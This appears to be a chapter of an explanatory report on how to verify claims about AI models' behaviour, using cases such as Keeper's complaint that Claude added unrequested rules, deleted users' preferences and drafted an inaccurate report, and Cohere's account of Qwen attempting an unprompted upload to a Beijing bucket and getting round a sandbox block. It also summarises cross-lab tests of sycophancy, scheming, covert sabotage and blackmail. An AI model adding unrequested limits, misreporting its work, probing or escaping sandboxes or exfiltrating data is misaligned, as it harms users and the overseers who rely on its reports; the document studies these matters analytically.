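Checking the original report also reveals small changes in the retellings. Hindustan Times attributes the remark that the report "almost started a war" to one source, while Feng attributes it to CNN's "sources". Checking the original also prevents double counting, because the articles from Beijing, Singapore and Delhi all depend on CNN, as does a comment from the technology site Ars Technica that Feng quotes. If CNN's report has a likelihood ratio of 5, it raises a prior of 5 per cent to 21 per cent. A reader who treated the four retellings as independent reports would multiply the odds by 625 and arrive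 at 97 per cent.

The American officers had made a similar mistake. The analyst used AI a second time to turn the chatbot's findings into a standard intelligence report, and the people who received it treated it as ordinary intelligence. They learned that a chatbot had identified the cargo only when someone looked more closely, shortly before the planned boarding.

### Records that only the accuser holds

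In 2026 American AI companies accused Chinese competitors of copying their models. These accusations are about the conduct of developers, not models, but they are good examples of claims where the accuser keeps the evidence.

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, published the most detailed accusation on 23 February. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is common and legitimate, but Anthropic's terms forbade this use of it, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. It attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three, which is less than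 1 per cent of the total.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with "high confidence" from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. Some of its industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

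These claims are specific, and a false one would embarrass Anthropic if it came out. But the post includes no logs or account records, and the one prompt it prints only approximates those Anthropic saw. Outsiders can look up MiniMax's product plans and the profiles of Moonshot's staff, but they have no records from Anthropic to compare them with. They also can't check how Anthropic separated the three companies' requests from everyone else's. The post says that resellers mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so the totals depend on how well Anthropic sorted them.

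Anthropic had reasons to withhold some of this, because logs may contain customers' data and a full account of its detection methods would help people evade them. It also had a policy interest, since the same post argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic already supported.

In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes no reply from the accused companies. Most of the scepticism he describes was about hypocrisy, because Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay authors 1.5 billion dollars over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That settlement is not evidence about who opened the 24,000 accounts, though it may reduce sympathy for Anthropic. When he wrote, Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit, which could have forced both sides to produce records.

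On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. A second accusation strengthens the case if the accuser found the activity in its own logs by its own methods. But Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies. If OpenAI used those indicators to identify Moonshot, a mistake in them could have misled both companies.

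### Records divided between users and the company

In November 2026 several developers complained that Claude was sabotaging their work. They had logs of what Claude wrote on their machines, while Anthropic had the records from its own servers.

Jake Kozloski, head of the AI matchmaking company Keeper, made the most detailed complaint. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reproduces several of his posts. Kozloski had asked Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model, to search Keeper's code "for subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". According to Neon's output, Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone and had deliberately sabotaged a separate model for estimating IQ.

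Kozloski then published four redacted exhibits and a timeline. According to the timeline, Keeper's machine-learning lead said on 20 October to keep every preference unless it made the matching less accurate, and Claude agreed. Within about an hour and a half, two of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity, then skin tone, as protected and set them aside. On 22 October Claude told an engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay, but hours later the agent fixing the code deleted them. On 19 November Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was in use. Keeper says that about 6.5 per cent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Some lost more than skin tone, because a request for light skin and blue eyes disappeared whole.

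An engineer pulled the material for this record from the work logs, the code history and the company's Slack messages, Neon summarised it, and Keeper redacted the exhibits. Crémieux, a commentator whom Kozloski had invited to check the logs, disputed the claim that Claude had acted silently, pointing out that on 22 October Claude had told the engineer that the fix dropped those preferences, and that one line in the summary for code review mentioned it. Kozloski replied that nobody had asked for the rule, and that no human reads every line at a company producing about a million lines of code a week. Both may be right, but Crémieux had seen more than the public had, and the detail Crémieux added makes concealment less likely.

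Kozloski had released no logs for the IQ model when Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* appeared, so that charge was still supported only by his word and Neon's. He did offer to share his screen live with independent researchers, which would be useful, although he would control what they saw.

An audit like Neon's is a later interpretation by a competitor's model, not a record of what Claude did, and Kozloski had told the model to look for sabotage. Another developer asked Neon to find "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and it classified 142 of 413 changes to his code as "security theater". A confession from Claude is not a reliable record either. One user who questioned Claude about Keeper got it to write that this was sabotage, but a model answering in a new conversation usually has only what the user tells it about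 the old one. A complainant's own evidence can also contradict his claim. Youssof Al Toukhi, who makes mobile games, said that Claude had written 58 unwanted policies into his game, but his screenshot attributed about 40 of them to AI agents and the rest to colleagues or to defaults that nobody had built.

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He said some of the reports resembled "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. This explanation fits much of Keeper's timeline, but Arbus published no session records to support it.

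Arbus also disputed a comparison by Astropulse, a developer of image models. Astropulse had shown that a model built with Claude's help still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. Arbus said the Neon session had started from Claude's work, which would make the comparison unfair. He asked for the session IDs, which would let Anthropic find its own copy of the sessions. Astropulse said he was collecting the material.

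Anthropic's side of the record matters because a company can change a model's behaviour without leaving any sign in the user's log. Anthropic had done so in June. It wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model and its safeguards, that hidden measures would limit help with some research on building advanced language models. These included altering prompts and adjusting the model's internal activity, and Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After an outcry, which Goldman (2026) covers in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the company made the safeguards visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it apologised and called the invisible version "the wrong tradeoff". Arbus said that version had operated for only two days. A user's log from those days could have been authentic and complete on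 the user's side without showing why an answer was poor.

Those safeguards did not target work like Keeper's matching software. But the hidden measures also included changes to prompts, so the episode is still a reason to want more than a denial about training. Arbus did go further, saying that Anthropic was not in the practice of intentionally disrupting users' work.

Earlier complaints help set the source discount. In 2025 many developers said that Claude's code had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of throttling it. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) reports that the company found two bugs and denied ever lowering quality on purpose. Similar complaints spread in spring 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a director at the chipmaker AMD who no longer trusted Claude with complex engineering. *Anthropic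 says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then acknowledged engineering mistakes. In both cases users were right that something had gone wrong, which is some reason to believe the new reports of bad code. The cases give less support to claims about intent, and make the company's first response less reassuring.

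### Hashes and timestamps

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A tester can therefore post the hash of a log on the day of the run and keep the log private. When the tester later publishes the log, anyone can recalculate the hash. If it matches the posted one, nobody has altered the log since the tester posted the hash.

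A matching hash does not show that the log was true to begin with, because a forged log has a hash too. A dishonest tester could also post hashes for 20 versions and later reveal the convenient one. Posting a single hash that covers the whole collection is better. A tester with 40 logs can hash each one, put the 40 hashes in a list, and post the hash of the list. If the tester later publishes the list with only three logs, readers can verify those three and see that 37 are missing. Posting a hash of the test plan before the first run similarly protects against someone changing the plan to suit the results.

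The same method would suit a company that can't publish its evidence. In February, Anthropic could have posted a hash of a file listing the 24,000 accounts and its grounds for attributing each one. An outside auditor could then ask to see the entries for 30 accounts chosen at random, and Anthropic could not alter the file first without it failing to match the hash. If a tenth of the accounts were wrongly attributed, the sample would include at least one of them 96 per cent of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise the error.

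Git, the most common system for storing the history of code, calculates the hash of each saved change, or commit, partly from the hash of the commit before it. If Keeper uses Git, rewriting a commit from October would change every later hash, and anyone with an older copy could detect it. But whoever saves a commit can type any author and date. One of Keeper's exhibits is a commit that lists Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author, but that line alone does not prove that Claude wrote the rule.

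A trusted timestamp adds a date that the tester cannot choose. The tester sends the log's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the log. The signature proves that the log existed by then, provided the service is honest and has kept its signing key safe. It does not prove when the run took place, because someone could forge a log just before having it stamped.

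A user should hash and timestamp their own logs before sending session IDs to a company. If the company's copy later differs, the user can show that they did not change their logs after seeing that copy.

### Provider signatures and notarised sessions

A provider, the company that runs a model, could settle many arguments about authenticity by signing the model's responses. It would make each signature with a private key, a number it keeps secret, and publish a matching public key for checking signatures. A valid signature would show that the text came from the holder of the private key and that nobody had changed it. This would prevent users from inventing responses, and the provider could plausibly deny a real one only if somebody had stolen the key.

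The signature should cover the full input, the time and the model version as well as the response. If it covers only the response "Yes, delete them all", the user can attach it to a question about audit logs when the real question was about spam. Even if the signature covers everything, readers still have to trust the provider about which model version produced the response.

With an ordinary secure web connection, the user can be sure he has reached the provider's website, but he cannot prove to others what it sent. His computer and the website share the keys that protect the messages, so he could have made up the record himself. In a notarised web session, using a system such as TLSNotary, a third party called a notary holds part of the user's key, so the user cannot forge a message from the website without the notary's help. The notary can sign a statement about the session without reading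 its contents. The user can later reveal some passages and hide others, such as a password.

Notarisation doesn't require the provider's cooperation, so it is useful when a company refuses to sign anything. It shows that a particular website sent particular text, but not which model wrote it, and it fails if the user and the notary collude. Passages the user hides could include the prompt that explains the answer. If the provider keeps old conversations, a user who didn't arrange for a notary at the time can still notarise the page that displays the conversation.

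### Which model produced the answer?

If the model is open-weight, the tester can compare the hash of the downloaded file with the hash of the developer's release. A match confirms that the tester has the right file, but not that the published log came from running it.

Hardware attestation can link a log to the model that produced it. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer and can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot alter. The processor hashes the program as it loads, and the program can hash the model's parameters and the log. The processor then signs a statement containing these hashes. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of the published program and model. A match is strong evidence that this program ran this model and produced this log, provided the manufacturer is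 honest and nobody has broken the chip's protection. If the model's parameters are secret, outsiders can confirm only that two runs used the same parameters.

Statistical tests can help when a provider offers no attestation. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the provider's service and to a reference copy of the model, then compares how often each answer appears. Suppose the prompt asks for the name of an animal, and the reference copy answers "elephant" in 80 of 200 tries while the service does so in 50 of 200. If both were the same model with the same settings, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 500 such comparisons. With only 20 tries each, a difference of 8 elephants to 5 could easily be chance.

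A real difference does not prove that the provider has substituted another model, because a hidden instruction, a different randomness setting or a compressed version of the same model could also change the frequencies. The test also needs a trustworthy reference copy, and for a closed model the developer may have the only one. The test measures what the service provides now, so it cannot identify the model behind a transcript from last month unless someone ran the test then. A model's answer when asked its name is much weaker evidence, because a model trained on another model's answers may give that model's name.

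### Prompts missing from an authentic transcript

A genuine record from the named model may still leave out something that led to the behaviour. Suppose a campaign group publishes a signed exchange in which a model threatens to expose its operator's secrets. The signature is valid and the model is the one named, but the group has left out an earlier message asking the model to play a blackmailer in a film script. Without that message, the exchange gives a false impression of what the model does when nobody asks for a threat.

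The text missing from a record could be an earlier message, a standing instruction, a file the model read, notes saved from a previous session, or the output of another agent. A reader should ask for all of these. If the provider numbers and signs every request from an account, a gap in the numbers shows that something is missing, but an unbroken sequence doesn't rule out requests made from a second account. Rerunning the published prompt can also show whether it is enough on its own to produce the behaviour.

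| Doubt | Method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone alter the log later? | Hash published in advance | Whether the log was true at first |
| Did the log exist by a given date? | Trusted timestamp | When the run took place |
| Did the provider send this response? | Provider's signature | Whether the provider named the model honestly |
| What if the provider won't sign? | Notarised web session | Which model answered, and whether user and notary conspired |
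| Which program and parameters ran? | Hardware attestation | Flaws in the chip or dishonesty by its maker |
| Is a service running the model it advertises? | Statistical comparison with a reference copy | What it ran on other dates |
| Are prompts or runs missing? | Signed and numbered inputs, a list of runs hashed in advance, the other side's logs | Runs on another account or machine |

The most useful method depends on what the two sides dispute. In the Keeper case, they disagreed about what Claude had told the engineers and why it kept the rule. Arbus did not allege that Kozloski had forged his logs, so a signature on each response would have changed little. Investigators could largely settle what Claude had told the engineers by reading the full session logs. To find out why it kept the rule, they would also need Anthropic's records of any hidden instructions or safeguards active in those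 sessions.

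## Reproducing the behaviour and deciding what it shows

An authentic and complete log shows what a model did in one run. Investigators need more runs to find out how often the model does it, under what conditions and why. Outsiders can do much of this work on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, because Alibaba has released the weights and Cohere has published its traces and a script.

### What Cohere saw

The test took place on Friday 23 October 2026, three days before Cohere's post, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). The task came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's job, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Cohere asked Qwen to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads, and Qwen wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.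 It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, and tried to upload a short placeholder text to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket, a named online folder, in Beijing. Constantin adds that Qwen checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection.

This account, the clean re-run, the rate of fewer than one call in 100,000 and the claim that nobody had steered the model before the upload attempt all come from Cohere's own logs. Neither Cohere's post nor TechCrunch's report of the same day included a response from Alibaba.

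Cohere obtained much higher figures, up to 92 per cent, in later experiments where it wrote the start of a command and let Qwen finish it. Quoting 92 per cent as the frequency of unprompted upload attempts overstates that frequency by a factor of more than 90,000.

The public debate began with motive. Fears of espionage arose and faded within about a day, too little time for much new testing, so both the fears and the dismissals must have depended mostly on what people found plausible. It is better to consider motive last, after establishing what the claim is, what the traces contain, whether the behaviour recurs and whether other models share it.

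### Fixing the claim

The coverage of Qwen contains several claims, some broader than others. The narrowest is that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted to upload a test string to Beijing in one run. Cohere also makes a claim about how often such attempts occur. Its co-founder Nick Frosst said more broadly that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", which covers other models and other servers. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* disputes the belief that data cannot leave a company that runs a model on its own machines.

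The last claim sounds the most sweeping but needs the least evidence. One genuine attempt by any self-hosted model is enough to show that self-hosting guarantees nothing if the model can run commands on a machine with internet access. Supporting Frosst's statement requires testing several Qwen models, and estimating the rate requires a very large number of calls.

Wording and units also need care. The post's introduction calls the upload "a diagnostic file", which could suggest information about the machine, but Bot Mutiny describes placeholder text. The rate is per call in Constantin's article and per action in CNA's. An agent may make dozens of calls per task. If it makes 50, each with a one in 100,000 chance of an upload attempt, the chance per task is about one in 2,000.

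### Reading the traces

The traces let a reader confirm the order of events and see everything Qwen had read before it acted. Searching them for the Beijing address would help show where Qwen got it. If the address appeared in the prompt or in a file on the test machine, Qwen may have copied it. Otherwise, Qwen produced it from what it had learned in training.

Bot Mutiny reports that the initial sceptic was persuaded that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but was not persuaded that Alibaba had planted a backdoor and found no evidence that Qwen was deliberately hiding its intent. The finding about web addresses deserves more weight than the two negative ones, partly because it came from someone who had doubted Cohere. A trace shows what a model did but not how its developer trained it, so a planted backdoor and an accidental habit could leave identical traces.

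CNA and IBTimes UK reported in their headlines that Qwen had acted "secretly", presumably because it had written that it would use no tools. But it wrote its commands in the same log, where Cohere could read them. A tester could count how often Qwen writes that it will use no tools and then runs a harmless command. If this happens regularly, the contradiction before the upload was probably carelessness, but if it happens only before Qwen contacts outside servers, concealment becomes more plausible.

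An invented address is still a security problem. If nobody owns a storage bucket with that name, a stranger might be able to register it and collect whatever later copies of the model send there.

### Running the same test

A rerun tests Cohere's claim only if it uses the same model in the same way. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Alibaba distributes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in two numerical formats, BF16 and the more compact FP8. By default, the model reasons in writing before it answers and keeps its earlier reasoning as the conversation continues. Users can change these settings, but a tester who turned reasoning off could not look for the contradiction Cohere reported. Alibaba says the FP8 version performs almost identically to the original on benchmarks, but two versions with equal scores could still differ in a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 calls.

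Many people will test compressed copies of the model. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, describes running the 125-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer from compressed files of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes. In BF16, which uses two bytes per parameter, the model would take up 250 gigabytes. If a compressed copy tried to upload a file to the same bucket, this would support Cohere's claim, since compression is unlikely to introduce a particular address. Finding no such attempt would be weaker evidence against the claim, because compression might have removed the behaviour.

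Models with similar names can differ. Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next* reproduces a note from Alibaba saying that Qwen3.8-Flash is the official version based on Flash-Next, with additional features such as built-in tools. If someone tests Qwen3.8-Flash and does not find the behaviour, that result is about a closely related model, not the one Cohere accused.

The test machine should match too, including its files, transfer programs and network settings. The tester should keep it disconnected from the internet, as Cohere did, or the rerun could send a real file to a real server.

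### How many calls a rare behaviour needs

If a behaviour has probability *p* on each call, and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* calls is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, *n* has to be about 3 divided by *p*. At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, that is about 300,000 calls.

| Calls | Chance of seeing it at a rate of 1 in 100,000 | Chance at 1 in 1,000,000 |
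|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

A developer who runs the prompt ten times and sees nothing unusual has not refuted Cohere's claim, because we should expect ten clean runs whether Cohere is right or wrong. The same is true of Cohere's own clean rerun.

A rate given as an upper limit, such as the published "fewer than one in 100,000", is nearly impossible to disprove by running the model. Even 300,000 clean calls would not contradict it, because the true rate could be one in a million. Readers need the number of attempts and the number of calls to calculate a range.

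Suppose a tester saw one attempt in 150,000 calls. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 6 million to one in 27,000. Cohere expected up to 100 attempts a week for a service with 10 million weekly calls. The interval implies between about 2 and 370 for that service, if its calls resemble the tester's. A company that uses Qwen to summarise letters and gives it no way to run commands should see no attempts.

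Rates that testers calculate after noticing unexpected behaviour also tend to be too high, because testers who don't notice the behaviour don't calculate a rate. If the true rate were one in a million, a tester making 150,000 calls would have a 14 per cent chance of catching an attempt. A tester who caught one attempt would report a rate of one in 150,000, which is nearly seven times too high.

An average can also hide one prompt that triggers the behaviour far more often than the others. Suppose 1,000 prompts are run 100 times each, and one of them produces an upload attempt 1 per cent of the time while the rest never do. The average is one in 100,000, but 300 runs of that one prompt would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour. Running the others, even a million times, would never produce it. So it makes sense to run Cohere's original prompt a few hundred times before trying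 anything larger. At ten seconds per call, run one at a time, 300 calls take 50 minutes and 300,000 take 35 days.

The tester can also restart the original run from different points in the trace. If Qwen attempts an upload in 5 of 100 restarts after it has checked the transfer programs, but in none of 10,000 runs from the beginning, the rare step is its decision to inspect the machine, after which an upload is much more likely. An operator would then know to watch for that inspection.

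### Supplying the start of a command

Cohere looked for the trigger by prefilling, or writing the start of the model's output and letting the model continue. Constantin says Cohere used the start of Qwen's own command and sampled hundreds of completions. In 23 to 36 per cent of them, Qwen tried to contact 169.254.169.254, the address from which servers on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials, though it accepted that the reflex did not prove intent. Servers also use that address to look up harmless details, such as the region they are in, and the address appears in so much public documentation that a model could write it out of habit.

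Cohere then added a flag that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, which is not very surprising, because a download command needs an address. The share containing hosts on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent, and the most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

If all four figures are shares of the completions, about one address in eight was on the watchlist before Cohere added the flag, and one in four afterwards. So the 46-fold rise in watchlisted hosts came mostly from Qwen writing 23 times as many addresses overall. The one-in-eight figure is rough, since 0.5 per cent of a few hundred completions is only two or three. The original event was an upload, but the flag concerns downloads.

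The critics who objected to prefilling were right about what the method can measure, which becomes clear when one splits the probability in two:

*P*(contact with a watchlisted host) = *P*(the model writes the opening) × *P*(it names such a host | opening)

Prefilling estimates only the second factor. If Qwen writes the opening unaided in one call in 25,000, and the second factor is 23 per cent, it would contact a watchlisted host through such commands about once in 109,000 calls. If it writes the opening once in 25 million calls, it would do so about once in 109 million.

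A tester can vary the elicitation to see how much the behaviour depends on wording. They could supply openings for several other commands, including one that only lists files, and replace the security task with an accounting one. They should report every opening they try.

Cohere also ran an offline test unrelated to Beijing, in which Qwen tried to create a RAM disk (a storage area in the computer's memory) without administrator rights. When the sandbox blocked this, Qwen used a Linux trick to get round the restriction. This suggests that the model keeps looking for ways past an obstacle, which operators should know about, but it adds little to the case that Alibaba wants their files.

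### Running other models

To find out whether the behaviour Cohere reported is specific to Qwen or common among AI agents, a tester should run the same test on older Qwen models, a Chinese model from another developer, an American open-weight model and one of Cohere's own models.

Comparing rates of unprompted attempts takes a lot of computing. Suppose Qwen makes three attempts in 300,000 calls and another model makes none in the same number of calls. If both models had the same underlying rate, there would be a one in eight chance that all three attempts came from Qwen. Five attempts to none would be more convincing, because the chance of that would be only about 3 per cent. But at a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need around 500,000 calls to each model to expect five attempts from Qwen.

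Prefilling is much more useful here. If Qwen names a watchlisted host in 92 of 400 completions and another model does so in 12 of 400, the difference is far too large to be chance, and 800 calls were enough to find it. But the watchlist should not be biased towards one country. If an American model completes the same command with Amazon storage as often as Qwen completes it with Alibaba's, both have probably learned to use the servers that were common in their training data. A watchlist of only Chinese hosts would count Qwen's completions and miss the American model's.

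Ivan Zhang, another Cohere co-founder, said that his company's own models had picked up strange habits in training simulators and sometimes found creative ways to try to break out of their sandboxes. The admission is useful because it doesn't benefit Cohere, which sells those models to governments. It also makes it more likely that Qwen's behaviour was accidental.

### Habit, planted mechanism or effect of the test

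Developers train agents in thousands of simulated environments and reward them for finishing tasks. If many of Alibaba's environments saved files to its own cloud, Qwen may have learned to do so by default, as The Indian Express reports. That would explain the Alibaba address and the worthless placeholder text. It is also possible that somebody at Alibaba planted a mechanism for sending data back to the company, or that something about Cohere's test prompted the upload. Each explanation predicts different results.

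| Explanation | Predictions | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Habit from training | The model uploads files regardless of their value, and related Qwen models do the same | Put fake secrets beside worthless files; run older Qwen models |
| Planted mechanism | The model prefers valuable files, or attempts become much more frequent under some trigger | Let a simulated server accept the upload; vary the date, language and apparent owner of the machine |
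| Effect of the test | The behaviour stops when the cause is removed, and other models show it on the same machine | Rebuild the machine without any mention of Alibaba; run other models on it |

If the original attempt involved no prefilling, as Cohere says, then prefilling cannot explain it. If the test setup caused the attempt, the cause would have to be something else, such as an Alibaba address left in a settings file or a fault in the software that ran the model. Both are easy to check with the traces and a clean machine.

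Separating a habit from a planted mechanism is harder. A harmless-looking placeholder doesn't rule out theft, because a careful thief would also send a test message and check that it had arrived before sending anything valuable. Cohere's sandbox refused the connection, so nobody saw what Qwen would have done if the file had gone through. A simulated server that accepts the file would show whether the model goes back to writing its rule or starts looking for passwords.

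Investigators can use fake secrets to estimate the probability that a model was built to steal data. Suppose a machine holds ten files, one of which appears to contain customers' passwords. A model that uploads files out of blind habit would pick that file 10 per cent of the time, and a model built to steal data might pick it 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that before the test a habit seems 20 times as likely as a planted mechanism. If the model picks the password file in all three uploads, the odds of a planted mechanism rise by a factor of 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, and the probability rises from 5 per cent to 96 per cent. If it picks worthless files all three times, the probability falls to about 0.05 per cent.

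The tester would probably need prefilling or restarts to get three uploads, and a planted mechanism might respond differently to them. A model might also pick a password file just because its name stands out, so the experiment needs repeating with different file names.

### From behaviour to intent

"Deliberate" here can mean that Alibaba intended the model to send data home, or that the model was pursuing a goal of its own when it ran the commands. A mechanism planted by Alibaba could work even if the model had nothing resembling a goal, and the model could work towards an upload that Alibaba never wanted. Evidence about Alibaba's intentions therefore doesn't settle whether the model had a goal, or vice versa.

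Cohere is slightly too pessimistic in saying that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can tell a planted mechanism from a remnant of training. Outsiders can use decoys, simulated servers and comparisons to show that one explanation is much more likely than the other. But they cannot rule out every planted mechanism, because its trigger might be a phrase or a date that nobody thinks to try.

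Alibaba could do more with little effort by searching its training environments for the bucket's name and saying who owns the bucket. If hundreds of practice tasks saved files there, and Alibaba published some of them, a habit learned in training would be by far the best explanation. A statement that the behaviour was accidental, without such evidence, would be much less convincing.

Based on the published evidence, the behaviour is probably a training habit. That explanation accounts for the placeholder text and the company's own address, and other developers have seen similar oddities in their models. Behaviour that occurs in fewer than one call in 100,000 and sends nothing of value would also be a poor way to spy, unless the placeholder was only a first step. This conclusion relies more on general plausibility than on any experiment that tried to distinguish a training habit from spying.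 A single run in which Qwen sought out fake passwords would be good reason to revise it.

Operators can act before they know whether an upload was accidental or malicious, because a firewall blocks both equally well. Intent matters more to a government deciding whether to trust Alibaba's next model.

### When the model is closed

The provider of a closed model can change the model, its hidden instructions or its safeguards at any time, or withdraw the model. It may have a good reason, such as fixing the fault that the accuser has just reported, but the fix also removes the best means of checking the accusation.

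A failed replication is much weaker evidence against an accusation when the model is closed, because the provider may have silently fixed the fault before the rerun. Suppose a reader thinks an accusation is 50 per cent likely to be true, and an independent tester makes enough calls to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the behaviour if it is still present. If the model is open-weight and the tester sees nothing, the probability that the accusation is true falls to about 5 per cent. If the model is closed and providers silently fix 60 per cent of real faults before the rerun, there is a 62 per cent chance of a clean result even if the accusation is true, so the probability falls only to about 38 per cent.

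Repeating a test also costs more and depends on the provider's goodwill. At 2 cents a call, 300,000 calls would cost 6,000 dollars. The provider could close the tester's account if the test looks like an attack. Many services do not allow prefilling, so a tester might be unable to reproduce the follow-up experiments. Some show only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the tester might not see whether the model had written that it would use no tools.

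An accuser can reduce these problems by arranging the replication before publishing. It could give the prompt and settings to a second tester in confidence, and both could run them in the same week against a dated version of the model, if the provider offers one. They should also send the same ordinary prompts every day. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the provider had altered something, although a narrow fix might not affect those answers.

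The provider of a closed model has a large advantage over everyone else if it keeps records of its customers' calls, because it can search them for the behaviour without running new tests. A service with 10 million calls a week has enough data in one day to detect something that happens once in 100,000 calls. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for copies that run on other people's machines.

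## Who runs the test: rivals, governments and independent investigators

Outsiders who want to check a developer's account of its own model have to run their own tests or get permission to read its records. In 2025 and 2026, two competing companies, an American government agency, two nonprofit research groups and a British government institute examined models that someone else had built. Their interests and access differed, and some developers had more chance to respond than others.

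### Two competitors test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models are now far out of date, but the exchange is still a useful example because the companies were on poor terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier in August, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

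Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, looked for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), help with crimes, whistleblowing, self-preservation, and the ability to sabotage work without a monitor noticing. A version of Claude played the user in most conversations. They found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, and that o3 was the only model without a sycophancy problem. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than they expected to help with clearly harmful requests. Opus 4 was slightly more likely than the others to contact outsiders about apparent wrongdoing.

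OpenAI (2025) tested whether the Claude models followed an operator's instructions when users pushed against them, whether they resisted jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), and whether they made up facts or schemed, for example by claiming to have finished an impossible task. The Claude models did best at following the operator's instructions but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On factual questions they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which reduced false answers but made the models less useful. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming.

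Each company therefore published findings that favoured its competitor. Such findings usually deserve extra weight, but some of these deserve less than they seem to, because a test that a company built for its own models can make a competitor look better than it is. OpenAI's testers had written the prompts about conflicting instructions to defeat OpenAI's own models, then replayed the same prompts to Claude. If two models each fall for 10 per cent of all possible tricks, independently of each other, then 100 tricks chosen because they beat the first model will beat the second only about ten times, although neither model is better. OpenAI acknowledged that Claude's lead on this test was to be expected for this reason. Similarly, Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known faults in mind.

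Other features of the tests put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic ran most of its tests with software it had built for Claude. The software passed tool instructions to the model as ordinary text, and GPT-4o and o3 made obvious mistakes with tools in about 6 per cent of the conversations. Claude was much better at covert sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their set-up, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. Anthropic also had to leave out tests that required reading a model's private reasoning.

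Both companies warned against exact comparisons. They had tested the models through developer APIs with some external safety filters relaxed, so the results did not show how the models would behave in ChatGPT or the Claude app.

The companies exchanged results before publication, which Bowman and colleagues say was meant to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. OpenAI made a useful concession in its own post, writing that Anthropic's findings about harmful requests broadly matched problems it was already working on. It added that GPT-5, released after the tests, was much better, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish results about its models. This gave both a good reason not to exaggerate, but it could also have made them too polite, and an outsider cannot tell which effect was larger.

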